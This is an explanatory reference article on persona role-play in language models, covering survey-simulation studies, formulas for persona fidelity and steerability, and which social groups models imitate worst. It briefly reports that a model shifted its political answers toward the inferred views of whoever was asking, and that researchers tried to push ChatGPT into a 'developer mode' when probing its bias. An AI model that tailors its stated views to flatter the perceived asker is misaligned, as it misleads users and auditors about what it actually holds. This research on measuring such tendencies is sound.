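# What uneven persona role-play reveals about a language model's default values

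## Personas, defaults and the inference from one to the other

Persona role-play is the practice of telling a large language model to answer as a particular person, character or member of a group. Market researchers use it to try out product ideas before they recruit real consumers, and political scientists use it to pilot surveys. A model usually imitates some groups better than others, and its answers often drift back toward the ones it gives without an assigned role. This unevenness is a defect in a simulation, but some researchers also treat it as a measurement, because if the imitation fails in a regular way, the pattern might show which values the model falls back on.

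### Basic terms

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles, computer code and forum posts. The resulting base model has no fixed character. It can continue a speech by Barack Obama from its opening or supply the next reply in a forum quarrel. To do this well, it needs some representation of the speaker's beliefs, aims and habits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "personas" for the characters that a network learns to simulate in this way.

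Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, rewarding helpful and accurate replies over harmful or wrong ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines one of the many available characters, the Assistant persona, which becomes the model's usual role.

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as someone else. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three forms of it on questions from US opinion polls. They gave the persona's group as the answer to an earlier survey question, wrote a short self-description ("In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat"), or told the model to answer as if it were a Democrat. The default response is the model's answer to the same question without a persona prompt.

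Persona fidelity is how closely a model's answers under a persona match those of the real people or character the persona names. Steerability is how readily a prompt moves the answers in the requested direction. The next section gives formulas for both. A model can be steerable without having high fidelity. Under a Republican persona, for example, it may move far from its default response but still fall short of or overshoot what real Republicans say. A self-report questionnaire is a fixed set of items that asks the model about its own views or traits. Most were originally written to test people.

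### The inference in steps

The argument from persona errors to default values runs as follows.

1. A researcher has one model answer the same questions as a member of many different groups, and compares its answers with those of real members.
2. The errors share a direction. Whichever group the model speaks for, it tends to miss on the same side.
3. That direction leads toward the model's default response, or toward some other position that no persona prompt asked for.
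4. The researcher concludes that the model has a leaning of its own, which persona prompts only partly override.

Suppose that real members of three groups rate their support for a policy at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and that a model speaking for them answers 4, 6 and 8. With no persona, it answers 8. Every error is upward, and the largest is for the group furthest from 8. A natural reading is that the model starts from 8 and moves too little toward the groups that differ. If it had answered 3, 5 and 7 for the three groups, it would have overstated the first group's support and understated the third's. A general tendency to make groups too alike would explain those errors at least as well as a leaning toward any one position.

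Some published research relies on this reasoning. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a third agent with no persona. It assumes that the third agent's views reflect the model's inherent biases, and reports that the partisan agents drifted toward those views.

The method is appealing because developers partly decide how a chatbot describes itself, so its answers to direct questions about its values may be a product of training. When researchers at the University of East Anglia and in Brazil asked ChatGPT whether it was politically biased, it answered that it was impartial. When they tried to push it into a developer mode, it still described both itself and OpenAI as unbiased. A model can produce such a claim even if its answers on taxation or abortion are slanted. A question to a persona is about a farmer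 or a soldier rather than the model, so a trained self-description should affect the answer less. Training could still interfere, though, because post-training may also affect which characters a model plays convincingly.

The step from a shared direction to the model's own leaning is the most open to challenge. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), an authoritarian-left persona reliably moved models' economic answers leftward, but in the main estimate only 47.6% of its social answers went in the authoritarian direction. The persona is clearly hard to elicit, but the study's results do not show why. Authoritarian leftists may be rare in the training text, safety training may suppress authoritarian statements, or the cause may be something else.

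### Origins in simulated surveys

The work that made persona prompts popular in social science had a different purpose and treated bias differently. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) asked whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could stand in for human survey respondents. They objected to treating bias as one property of a whole model. They argued that GPT-3 contains many biases, each close to the outlook of some human group, and that the right context selects among them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model's links between ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those in real groups.

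To test this, they built "silicon samples". For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters, they wrote a first-person backstory from details the participant had reported, such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The correlation between the simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. It was almost perfect among strong partisans, but 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in those years among pure independents.

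Those figures need some care because the backstories stated each person's party and ideology, which largely predict a vote. The match was poorest for independents, whose party label is least informative, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists expect independents to be hard to predict in any case. In a more demanding test, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's survey answers and had to supply the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers was close to that in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a measure whose maximum is 1.

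The overall vote shares bear more directly on default values. GPT-3 underestimated the Republican share among the real respondents in 2012 (39.1% against 40.4%) and 2016 (43.2% against 47.7%). It overestimated the share in 2020 (47.2% against 41.2%), an election held after its training text ended. The inference from these errors to default values fails at its second step, because the errors have no common direction.

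Later studies complicate these findings. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines whether the eleven-answer test's conclusions hold when researchers vary choices such as the model, the amount of demographic detail and the way the model samples from the answer scale. Fidelity also varies with the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between items.

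### ChatGPT and its impersonations

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) put persona prompts to a new use, as a baseline for judging ChatGPT's default answers. ChatGPT had assured the researchers that it was impartial. They gave it the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each answer runs from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with no middle option. ChatGPT answered with no persona, as an average Democrat and an average Republican, and as a radical member of each party. Because its answers vary between runs, the researchers repeated every condition 100 times in shuffled order and averaged the results.

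Across the 62 statements, the default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the average Democrat persona and at −0.12 with those of the average Republican, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlations were 0.94 for the radical Democrat and −0.86 for the radical Republican. A placebo test used 62 politically neutral questions that ChatGPT itself had written. Both party personas agreed strongly with the default on these, as expected if the earlier gap came from politics rather than the party labels. In versions for Brazil and the United Kingdom, the default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a persona supporting Lula, the left-wing Brazilian leader, and at 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter.

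A high correlation shows that two sets of answers agree, but not why. ChatGPT's default may resemble a Democrat, or its Democrat persona may be little more than its default. No real Democrats or Republicans filled in the questionnaire for comparison. Motoki and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's own definitions of the two parties and on where the personas landed on the Political Compass chart. The average Republican persona is a little odd. Its answers were closer to the centre of the chart than the Democrat's, and it agreed more strongly with the first statement (2.41) than the average Democrat did (2.01), while the radical Republican mostly disagreed (0.81). Still, the default answers also fell on the left of the chart, and that result does not depend on how good the impersonations were.

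A second limit is that this design still relies on self-report. The default answers are ChatGPT's replies to a questionnaire addressed to it, and the personas only help to interpret them.

A smaller part of the study comes closer to the inference described above. The researchers had ChatGPT answer as members of various professions, reasoning that an unbiased mimic should reproduce each profession's known politics. As expected, the economist, professor and government employee resembled the Democrat persona. The businessman resembled the Republican, but less than the researchers had predicted. The soldier came out closer to the Democrat, although people with military service lean Republican in the United States, so this persona was inaccurate in the direction of the default. The size of the error is unclear, because the poll cited in the study found a gap of only five points among veterans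 and serving personnel (34% Republican, 29% Democrat), and again no actual soldiers answered the 62 statements.

Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a systematic bias to the left, and said they could not tell whether it came from the training data or the algorithm. In a follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025) found that both the degree and the direction of the skew depend on the theme.

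### Three senses of "the model's own default values"

Even a clean result would not settle whose values it had revealed, because "the model's own default values" can mean the answers the model gives without a persona, the preferences of the Assistant persona, or underlying preferences that every persona shares.

Answers given without a persona are the easiest to observe and require the fewest assumptions from a researcher. Santurkar and colleagues recorded them for nine models on 1,498 poll questions and compared them with the opinions of 60 US demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models with post-training were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. Persona prompts moved most models closer to the groups named, but by roughly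 the same amount for each group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. Models that were liberal overall also gave conservative answers about religion. Santurkar and colleagues decline to attribute opinions to the models, and treat the answers as reflections of the people who helped make the models.

The Assistant persona's preferences are what that character would choose, including in situations that no questionnaire covers. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to ascribe goals and values to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, and much riskier to ascribe them to the network that generates it. In ordinary use, the Assistant's preferences and the default responses mostly coincide because the Assistant is the one answering. But they can differ, since even a base model, which has had no post-training, gives default responses. Post-trained models can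 also drift from the persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual role. Conversations with a distressed user, or about the model's own workings, can move it away from the Assistant even without a persona prompt. An answer from late in such a conversation may be poor evidence of what the Assistant prefers.

A shared layer of preference would be present whichever character the model played, whether Republican, pirate or Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed views of it. On one, the network is an alien creature with its own aims, nicknamed the shoggoth, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. On the other, the network works like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims apart from theirs. Errors that recur across many personas could come from something beneath them all, but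 the operating-system view can also explain them if traits of the Assistant leak into the other characters. Direct evidence is mixed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that some information about preferences carries over between personas, but they found no clear point of attraction independent of the personas.

Evidence for default values in one of these senses is therefore not necessarily evidence for them in another. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this by comparing models' default moral choices between two options with their choices after seeing a cue that favoured one option, such as an emotional appeal or a user's stated preference. These cues were not persona prompts, but the same logic applies. In 44% of the triage cases where a model had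 shown no default preference, cues for one option moved it significantly more than matching cues for the other. An audit of default responses alone would have classified those models as neutral. In some cases where a model had a very strong default preference, it was easier to move away from that preference than further toward it.

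## How fidelity and steering are measured

Researchers have several formulas for persona fidelity and several for steerability. The choice of formula affects what can be inferred about a model's default values from its persona errors, because two formulas can give different results for which group the model imitates badly or which direction it is easier to steer in.

### Turning answers into distributions

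Most of the formulas start from a distribution, the share of answers that goes to each option. For people, researchers get this by counting survey responses, sometimes with weights that correct for over- or under-sampled groups.

Researchers measure a model's distribution of answers in more than one way. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability the model gave each answer letter as its next token, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. They left out the "Refused" option and compared refusals separately. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark drawn from 20 datasets of human surveys and experiments. They used letter probabilities only for base models and asked post-trained models to write out percentages ("Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%"), which predicted human answers better in their tests. Other researchers ask for one answer from each simulated respondent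 and count the results.

The method can change the result a good deal. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tried two of these methods on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes. They measured the gap between model and human distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The gap was 0.011 to 0.023 when models wrote out percentages, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they picked a single answer per person.

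### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring their signs:

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, and the model's shares are 60% and 40%, the TVD is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. A tenth of the model's answers would have to change for its shares to match the human ones.

TVD doesn't depend on the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question to which every person answers "A great deal", while one model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". The TVD is 1 for both models, although the first is closer to the human answer.

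They therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. With four options numbered 1 to 4, the model that answers "A fair amount" is one step away and the model that answers "Not at all" is three steps away. Their alignment score divides this distance by the largest one possible, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over questions:

alignment = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

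Here W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. The two models score 0.67 and 0. The measure simplifies by treating all neighbouring options as equally far apart. Options such as "About the same" need special handling when they come last in the list, so Santurkar and colleagues placed them at the average position of the others.

A single distance combines different kinds of error, so *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the difference in means separately from the difference in standard deviations, a measure of spread. Suppose a group's real answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, and the model answers 3 for every member. The model matches the group's mean of 3 but flattens the variation in its answers, giving a standard deviation of 0 instead of 1.41.

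### The SimBench score

Whether a TVD of 0.10 is good depends on the question. If people split almost evenly, a model could achieve it by giving every option the same share. Hu and colleagues correct for this by comparing the model with exactly that strategy:

S = 100(1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each option an equal share. When people split 70/30 and the model splits 60/40, the model's distance from the human distribution is 0.10 and the uniform distribution's is 0.20, so S = 50. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does only as well as the uniform distribution scores 0. Ten of the 45 models tested had negative averages, and the best reached 40.80.

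The formula is unstable when human opinion is almost evenly split. If people split 52/48 and the model splits 60/40, the model is 0.08 from human opinion, human opinion is 0.02 from an even split, and S falls to −300. If people split exactly 50/50, S is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average TVD(P,U) across the whole dataset. If that average were 0.20, the same answer would score 60.

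The score has a more serious limitation for studying default values. A low score shows that a model imitates a group poorly, but not in which direction it errs. If people split 70/30, for example, a model that splits 60/40 and one that splits 80/20 both score 50, although the first understates the majority and the second exaggerates it.

Predictions about individuals need a baseline too. On the General Social Survey, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with the same demographic traits. It was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. Without this baseline, an accuracy of 58% might have looked like evidence that a model could imitate individuals well.

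### Displacement and proximity

Measuring steering also requires knowing the model's default position. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 12 ideological personas and a 70-item political questionnaire, and recorded two distances. Displacement is the distance between the model's default answer and its answer under the persona. Proximity is the distance between the persona answer and the target, so smaller is better.

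A model might score 70 by default on a scale from 0 to 100, 92 with a persona aimed at 100, and 15 with a persona aimed at 0. It moves 22 points toward 100 and 55 points toward 0, so it appears easier to steer toward 0. But it ends 8 points from the first target and 15 from the second, so it appears to follow the persona aimed at 100 better. Both descriptions are correct, and they conflict because the default is off-centre. The same thing happened with the economic personas in the study. Bućan and colleagues describe displacement (distance from the default) as effort and proximity (closeness to the target) as attainment.

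Neither distance measures fidelity, because the study set its targets at the ends of the scale rather than at the positions of real socialists or authoritarians. A persona could match its target exactly and still exaggerate the views of the people it is meant to represent.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tried to take the starting point into account. They put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" in the prompt as principles, then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. Their steerability index is how much steering reduces the Wasserstein distance to the most extreme possible profile, divided by the distance between the two extremes. In a simplified version with single percentages, a model that shows a trait 80% of the time and rises to 95% has an index of 0.15. If steering the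 other way lowers it from 80% to 30%, the index is 0.50.

This puts different models on a common scale, but the starting point still limits how far a model can move in each direction. From 80%, the index can reach at most 0.20 upward and 0.80 downward. The upward push has the smaller index, but it achieved 75% of its available room, compared with 62.5% for the downward push.

A prompt can also move answers it was not meant to affect. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) splits steering error into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the movement requested. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement. Suppose a persona should move a model from 50 to 90 on an economic scale and leave it at 60 on a social scale, but the model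 ends at 80 on both. The miscalibration is 10/40 = 0.25. The total movement is √(30² + 20²) ≈ 36, so the side-effect score is 20/36 ≈ 0.55.

Chang and colleagues studied requests to rewrite text, such as making it more formal, rather than political personas. The median side-effect score was still 0.718 for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B. Displacement can also include side effects, because Bućan and colleagues measured it across both political axes at once. The example above would count as a displacement of 36, including the unrequested social shift.

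### Log-odds and steering asymmetry

For choices between two options, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* uses a change in log-odds. The odds of an option are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and steerability toward A is

s(A) = ln(odds of A after a push toward A) − ln(odds of A with no push)

The formula for B is the same with the letters exchanged. Steering asymmetry is s(B) − s(A), and a positive value means B is the easier direction.

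Suppose a model chooses each option half the time. A push toward A raises A to 55%, and a matching push toward B raises B to 80%. Then s(A) = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 and s(B) = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so the asymmetry is 1.19 despite the neutral default. If the push toward A had lowered A to 45%, s(A) would have been −0.20, which the study calls a backfire.

Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, which is reasonable because moving a model from 98% to 99% halves its remaining exceptions. But the choice of scale can then determine which direction appears easier to steer. For example, a model might choose B 80% of the time by default. A push toward B raises this to 92%, a gain of 12 points, and a push toward A raises A from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points. A is the easier direction in percentage points, but B is easier in log-odds, where the gains are 1.06 for B and 0.77 for A. An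 asymmetry is easiest to interpret when the default is close to 50%.

A model that picks A in all eight trials would have infinite odds of picking A, so the study adds half a choice to each count, which gives odds of 8.5 to 0.5. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the model's log-probability for one answer from its log-probability for the other, which avoids counting. Repeated runs also differ by chance. When the direction-flipped study repeated its unpushed condition, choice rates changed by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. The pushes shifted choice rates by 12 to 18 points, so chance alone cannot account for the effects.

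### Recovering a default from persona errors

None of these measures shows directly whether persona errors lead back to a default. A small model makes that inference explicit. It is this reference's own illustration and not a published method. Suppose that a model's answer for a group is a weighted average of the group's true score and the model's default:

y = (1 − w)h + wd

Here h is the group's true score, d is the default, and w is the strength of the pull toward the default, from 0 (none) to 1 (the persona prompt has no effect). With a default of 30 and a pull of 0.25, three groups give these results:

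| True score (h) | Model's answer (y) | Error (y − h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 80 | 67.5 | −12.5 |

The error for the group at 80 is five times that for the group at 20, although the pull is the same for both. Under this model the error equals w(d − h), so it grows with the group's distance from the default. Unequal fidelity is therefore not enough to show that a language model handles some groups differently, because the groups it portrays less accurately may be further from its default.

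A researcher who knew only h and y could recover w and d by fitting a straight line to the three points. The line has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 7.5. The slope is 1 − w, so w = 0.25. The intercept is wd, so d = 7.5/0.25 = 30. The fitted line crosses the line of perfect imitation, y = h, at this default, so the model would imitate without error a group whose position was 30.

The invented policy ratings in the previous section can test the method. The real groups' ratings were 2, 5 and 8. Model answers of 4, 6 and 8 give a slope of two-thirds and a recovered default of 8, which was the model's actual answer without a persona. Answers of 3, 5 and 7 give the same slope but a recovered default of 5. Both models shrink the differences between groups by a third, so they differ only in the default toward which they pull the answers.

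### When the recovered default misleads

The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong for every group. If the default is still 30 but the pull is 0.5 for the group at 20, 0.25 for the group at 50 and 0.1 for the group at 80, the answers become 25, 45 and 75, and the fitted line gives a default of 40. Three exact points would show that the relationship isn't a straight line, but noisy results from dozens of groups might hide this.

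Some evidence suggests that pull varies. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns and found that they converged more strongly on the model's default in high-stakes domains. The study compared domains rather than social groups, but it gives little reason to assume that pull is constant across tasks.

Caricature makes the slope greater than 1, because the model exaggerates the differences between groups instead of shrinking them. w is then negative, but the formula still returns a default. Suppose that a model answers correctly for the groups at 20 and 50 but gives 95 for the group at 80. The slope is 1.25, the intercept is −7.5, and the recovered default is −7.5/−0.25 = 30. This is the same default as in the first example, but this model's answers are not pulled toward 30, since it only exaggerated its answer for one group.

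Chen and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in four models. The gap between the most and least favourable demographic segments on a question was two to four times as large in the simulated answers as in the real ones. They also calculated a stereotyping index, which is the share of variation in the model's answers that group membership explains, minus the same share for real people's answers. If 40% of people in one group and 60% in an equally large group support a policy, membership explains 4% of the variation. If the model's figures are 10% and 90%, membership explains 64%, and the index is 0.60.

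Their most striking case was confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real respondents and up to 67% in a model. Typical excesses were far smaller. Across models, surveys and prompt formats, the median index lay between 0.03 and 0.14, apart from one combination in which 85% of the output was unusable. The index can also rise when a model doesn't exaggerate the group averages. If it gives every member of a group the group's correct average answer, membership explains all the variation. The gap between groups corresponds more closely than the index does to the slope in the pull model.

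The wording of the persona can also change the slope. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans with full political profiles showed exaggerated hostility toward the other party. Removing only the statement about feelings toward the parties brought the result into line with the American National Election Studies. A slope above 1 may therefore come partly from the prompt. The study also cites evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, which would produce the lopsided pattern in the example above.

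### Compression toward the midpoint

Random error can imitate a default almost perfectly. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed why in work on human judgments of probability. They imagined a person who estimates how common an event is by checking a series of memories, and who misreads each one with a small probability e. Mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If the true proportion is p, the expected estimate is

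p + e − 2ep

At p = 0.5, the random mistakes cancel out on average. Below 0.5, there are more absences to misread as occurrences, so the estimate is too high on average, and above 0.5 it is too low.

Rearranging the formula gives (1 − 2e)p + 2e(0.5), which is the pull model with w = 2e and a default of 0.5. Suppose a language model simulates a group's yes-or-no answers and flips one in eight at random. Groups with true support of 20%, 50% and 80% then appear to have 27.5%, 50% and 72.5%. The fitted slope is 0.75, as before, and the recovered default is 50%. A researcher might conclude that the language model has moderate values when it has only made random mistakes. The same happens on scales with more than two options if some answers are blind guesses, because guesses spread evenly over the options average to the midpoint.

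Models also avoid extreme ratings for reasons that may be unrelated to random error. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models grading other material compressed their scores toward the centre of the scale. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) distinguishes this compression from a general shift in ratings. When models predicted people's ratings of videos, Qwen's predictions clustered around the midpoint. Gemini's were mostly too low, averaging 2.66 against 3.51 for the human participants, but they followed the order of the human ratings better (a correlation of 0.38, against 0.24 for Qwen).

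The pull model does not account for a shift like Gemini's. If a language model answers exactly 10 points too low for every group, the slope is 1, and calculating the position it pulls the groups toward requires dividing by zero. No such position exists, even though the language model leans consistently in one direction.

Small human samples make the true scores look more scattered than they are, which lowers the fitted slope and moves the recovered default toward the average of the groups studied. Hu and colleagues did not combine traits into groups such as women aged 30 to 49, because those groups would have been too small for reliable distributions.

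### Checking against the observed default

One can check the recovered d by asking the model the same questions with no persona and comparing its answers with d. In the first example, a default answer of 30 would match. If the persona errors instead implied a d of 50 while the model's default answer was 30, midpoint compression would explain the errors better than a pull toward the default.

The check is only informative on questions where the default is far from both the midpoint and the average human answer. A model that knows little about a group might reasonably guess the national average, so its errors would point toward that average. Changing the scale can also help separate midpoint compression from a real leaning. For example, a researcher can ask for the right top rate of income tax on a scale of 0 to 100% and then on a scale of 0 to 80%. Midpoint compression should move the recovered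 default from 50% to 40%, while a real leaning toward 30% should stay where it is.

Published results often omit this comparison. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers in the range of Catholic European countries, and that country personas only partly recovered each country's values. A pull toward a Western default would produce that result. Testing for such a pull requires knowing whether the errors for different countries converge on the Catholic European position or on some other point. "Typical person" is also a persona, so those answers may differ from the default response.

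The observed default also depends on the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured the distance between Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and those of real Democrats on 30 strongly partisan questions, using a Wasserstein distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.258 with no information about who was asking, 0.269 when the asker claimed to be a student, 0.314 for a retiree and 0.324 for "an ordinary American", but 0.675 when the prompt contained a conservative cue. A recovered default that falls within the range of the prompts without that cue is a reasonable match, and closer agreement would not mean much because the observed default itself varies that much between them.

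## Which social groups models simulate worst

Language models lose the most accuracy when a prompt names a group by its religious practice, and the least when it names a gender or an age group. This result comes from SimBench, the benchmark on which the best of 45 models scored 40.80 out of 100. To compare groups, Hu and colleagues used five large surveys covering Africa, Latin America, Europe, the United States and a wider set of countries. For each question, they scored a model's predictions of the whole survey population's answers and of one group's answers, then subtracted the first score from the second. The average changes for leading models of early 2025 were as follows.

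| Trait named in the prompt | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Models clearly did worst on religious practice, but the margins of error are too wide to rank politics, religious affiliation and income against one another. Each figure covers a whole trait rather than a particular group, so the figures don't show whether models did worse on devout people or on people who never pray. Like all SimBench scores, they also don't show in which direction the models erred.

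Part of the pattern may reflect how much the groups differ from everyone else. Suppose 50% of a country and 80% of its regular worshippers support a policy, and a model predicts 55% for the country and 65% for the worshippers. Its error is 5 points for the country and 15 for the worshippers, although it made some use of the label (if it had ignored the label, the error would have been 25). If 52% of men support the policy, a model that ignores gender and predicts 55% is only 3 points off. Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which groups disagreed strongly, so they regard the losses as a likely upper bound.

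A label can also have little effect because it predicts little about real people's answers. Hu and Collier (2024) found in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that demographic, social and behavioural traits explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments in existing subjective labelling datasets. Persona prompts helped more where those traits explained more of the variation. A large model given such prompts captured 81% of the variation that a linear regression trained on the human answers could explain. A model may therefore be right to barely change its answer when a prompt mentions someone's age.

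The leading SimBench models also wrote out percentages for the group instead of playing a role. Their losses are therefore errors of prediction, and treating them as failures of role-play requires a further inference.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that the default responses of all nine models they tested poorly matched the views of frequent worshippers, Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. They noted that almost none of the workers whose feedback shaped OpenAI's post-trained models were over 65.

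Persona prompts for 22 groups did not close the gaps, even though the scoring favoured the models. Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompt forms on each of 500 contentious questions and counted only the one that worked best.

### Who gets counted, and how

Studies disagree about whether models represent social groups, partly because many never compare the groups. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers available online before December 2024. Of these, 29% concluded that models are representative, 34% that they are partly so, and 32% that they are not. Among the papers that concluded models are representative, 30% gave only an overall result, compared with 10% of those that concluded they are not. Among the papers on race, 47% of those with a positive conclusion did not list the racial categories they had used, compared with 9% of those with a negative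 one. Only 22% of all the papers included any gender besides male and female.

These percentages are a good reason to distrust an overall score as a guide to which groups a model gets wrong. They do not measure how often persona prompts succeed, because the review also covers models that give advice or label text, and it counts a successful attempt to remove bias as a positive conclusion.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested some groups that earlier work had often left out. They gave five open-weight models personas from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, using nine types of prompt. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person, or presented the persona's details as an interview. It signaled the group through a title and surname, a plain description, or a set of category labels.

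When the models wrote self-descriptions in one task, those for nonbinary personas were the most alike and contained the most words that set them apart from descriptions of the groups treated as the norm. Descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were also flatter than those for other ethnic groups, and descriptions for Black personas repeatedly used words such as "resilience" and "strength". Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so these results don't directly measure persona fidelity. They assumed that race and gender alone should not make people's self-descriptions so easy to tell apart.

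Changing the prompt could eliminate a stereotype. When OLMo-2-32B received an English prompt of the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were in another language. When the prompt used the same description in an interview format, none were. Across the five models, using the interview format and identifying personas by surname generally gave less stereotyped results. A researcher who tried only one format could easily have mistaken an effect of wording for a fixed stereotype of Hispanic people.

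The ranking changed when the models answered survey questions. Lutz and colleagues compared the models' answers to 100 questions with those of eight groups of Americans, using the Wasserstein distance, where a lower score means a closer match. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.12 for Black women and men, 0.15 for White women and 0.16 for White men. Random answers scored 0.25. If persona answers shifted toward opinions typical of White Americans, the order should have been the reverse.

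### Missing knowledge

A model may imitate a group badly because it learned little about that group in training. Some SimBench results support this explanation. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The correlation was 0.79 with a test of instruction following, 0.71 with ratings from chatbot users and 0.48 with competition mathematics. Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without it and 39.46 with it.

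Eight models is a small sample, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The correlation also uses overall scores, not the losses from naming a group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, lost 3.13 points when the prompt named a group, and GPT-4.1 lost 3.94. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower overall score than either (32.89) but lost only 1.27. If ignorance about particular groups caused the losses, the models with the most knowledge should have lost the least.

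Models have become much more capable since early 2025, so repeating the comparison with current ones would help test whether missing knowledge is the main cause. If it is, the losses for religious and political groups should have shrunk.

### Predicting a group and answering as a member

A more direct test for ignorance is to give one model two tasks about the same group. In the prediction task, it estimates what share of the group would choose each answer. In the role-play task, it answers as a member. Suppose that 80% of a religious group oppose a policy, and that the model opposes it only 30% of the time by default. If the model predicts 50% and answers "oppose" half the time in role, it probably lacks accurate information about the group's opinion. If it predicts 78% but answers "oppose" only half the time in role, it has the information but doesn't use it. A pull toward the default is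 a good explanation of the role-play error only in the second case.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models both to estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each answer and to produce a string of 30 simulated answers from that group. Every model had a larger error, measured by total variation distance, when it produced the string. The increase ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus, whose error rose from 0.226 to 0.325. Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363.

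Some of that increase is unavoidable because thirty answers cannot reproduce most distributions exactly. Even perfect sampling from the real distribution would have given an average error of 0.115. The models also produced the whole string of answers at once, which is a different task from speaking as one person.

Meister and colleagues included a simpler test with a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads, so the models had this information. Their written percentages and their strings of 30 flips came close to that probability, but the next-token probabilities they assigned to "H" and "T" did not. A preference for heads is an implausible explanation. A model can fail to use information it has for reasons unrelated to values, so a gap between prediction and role-play does not establish a default value without evidence about the gap's direction.

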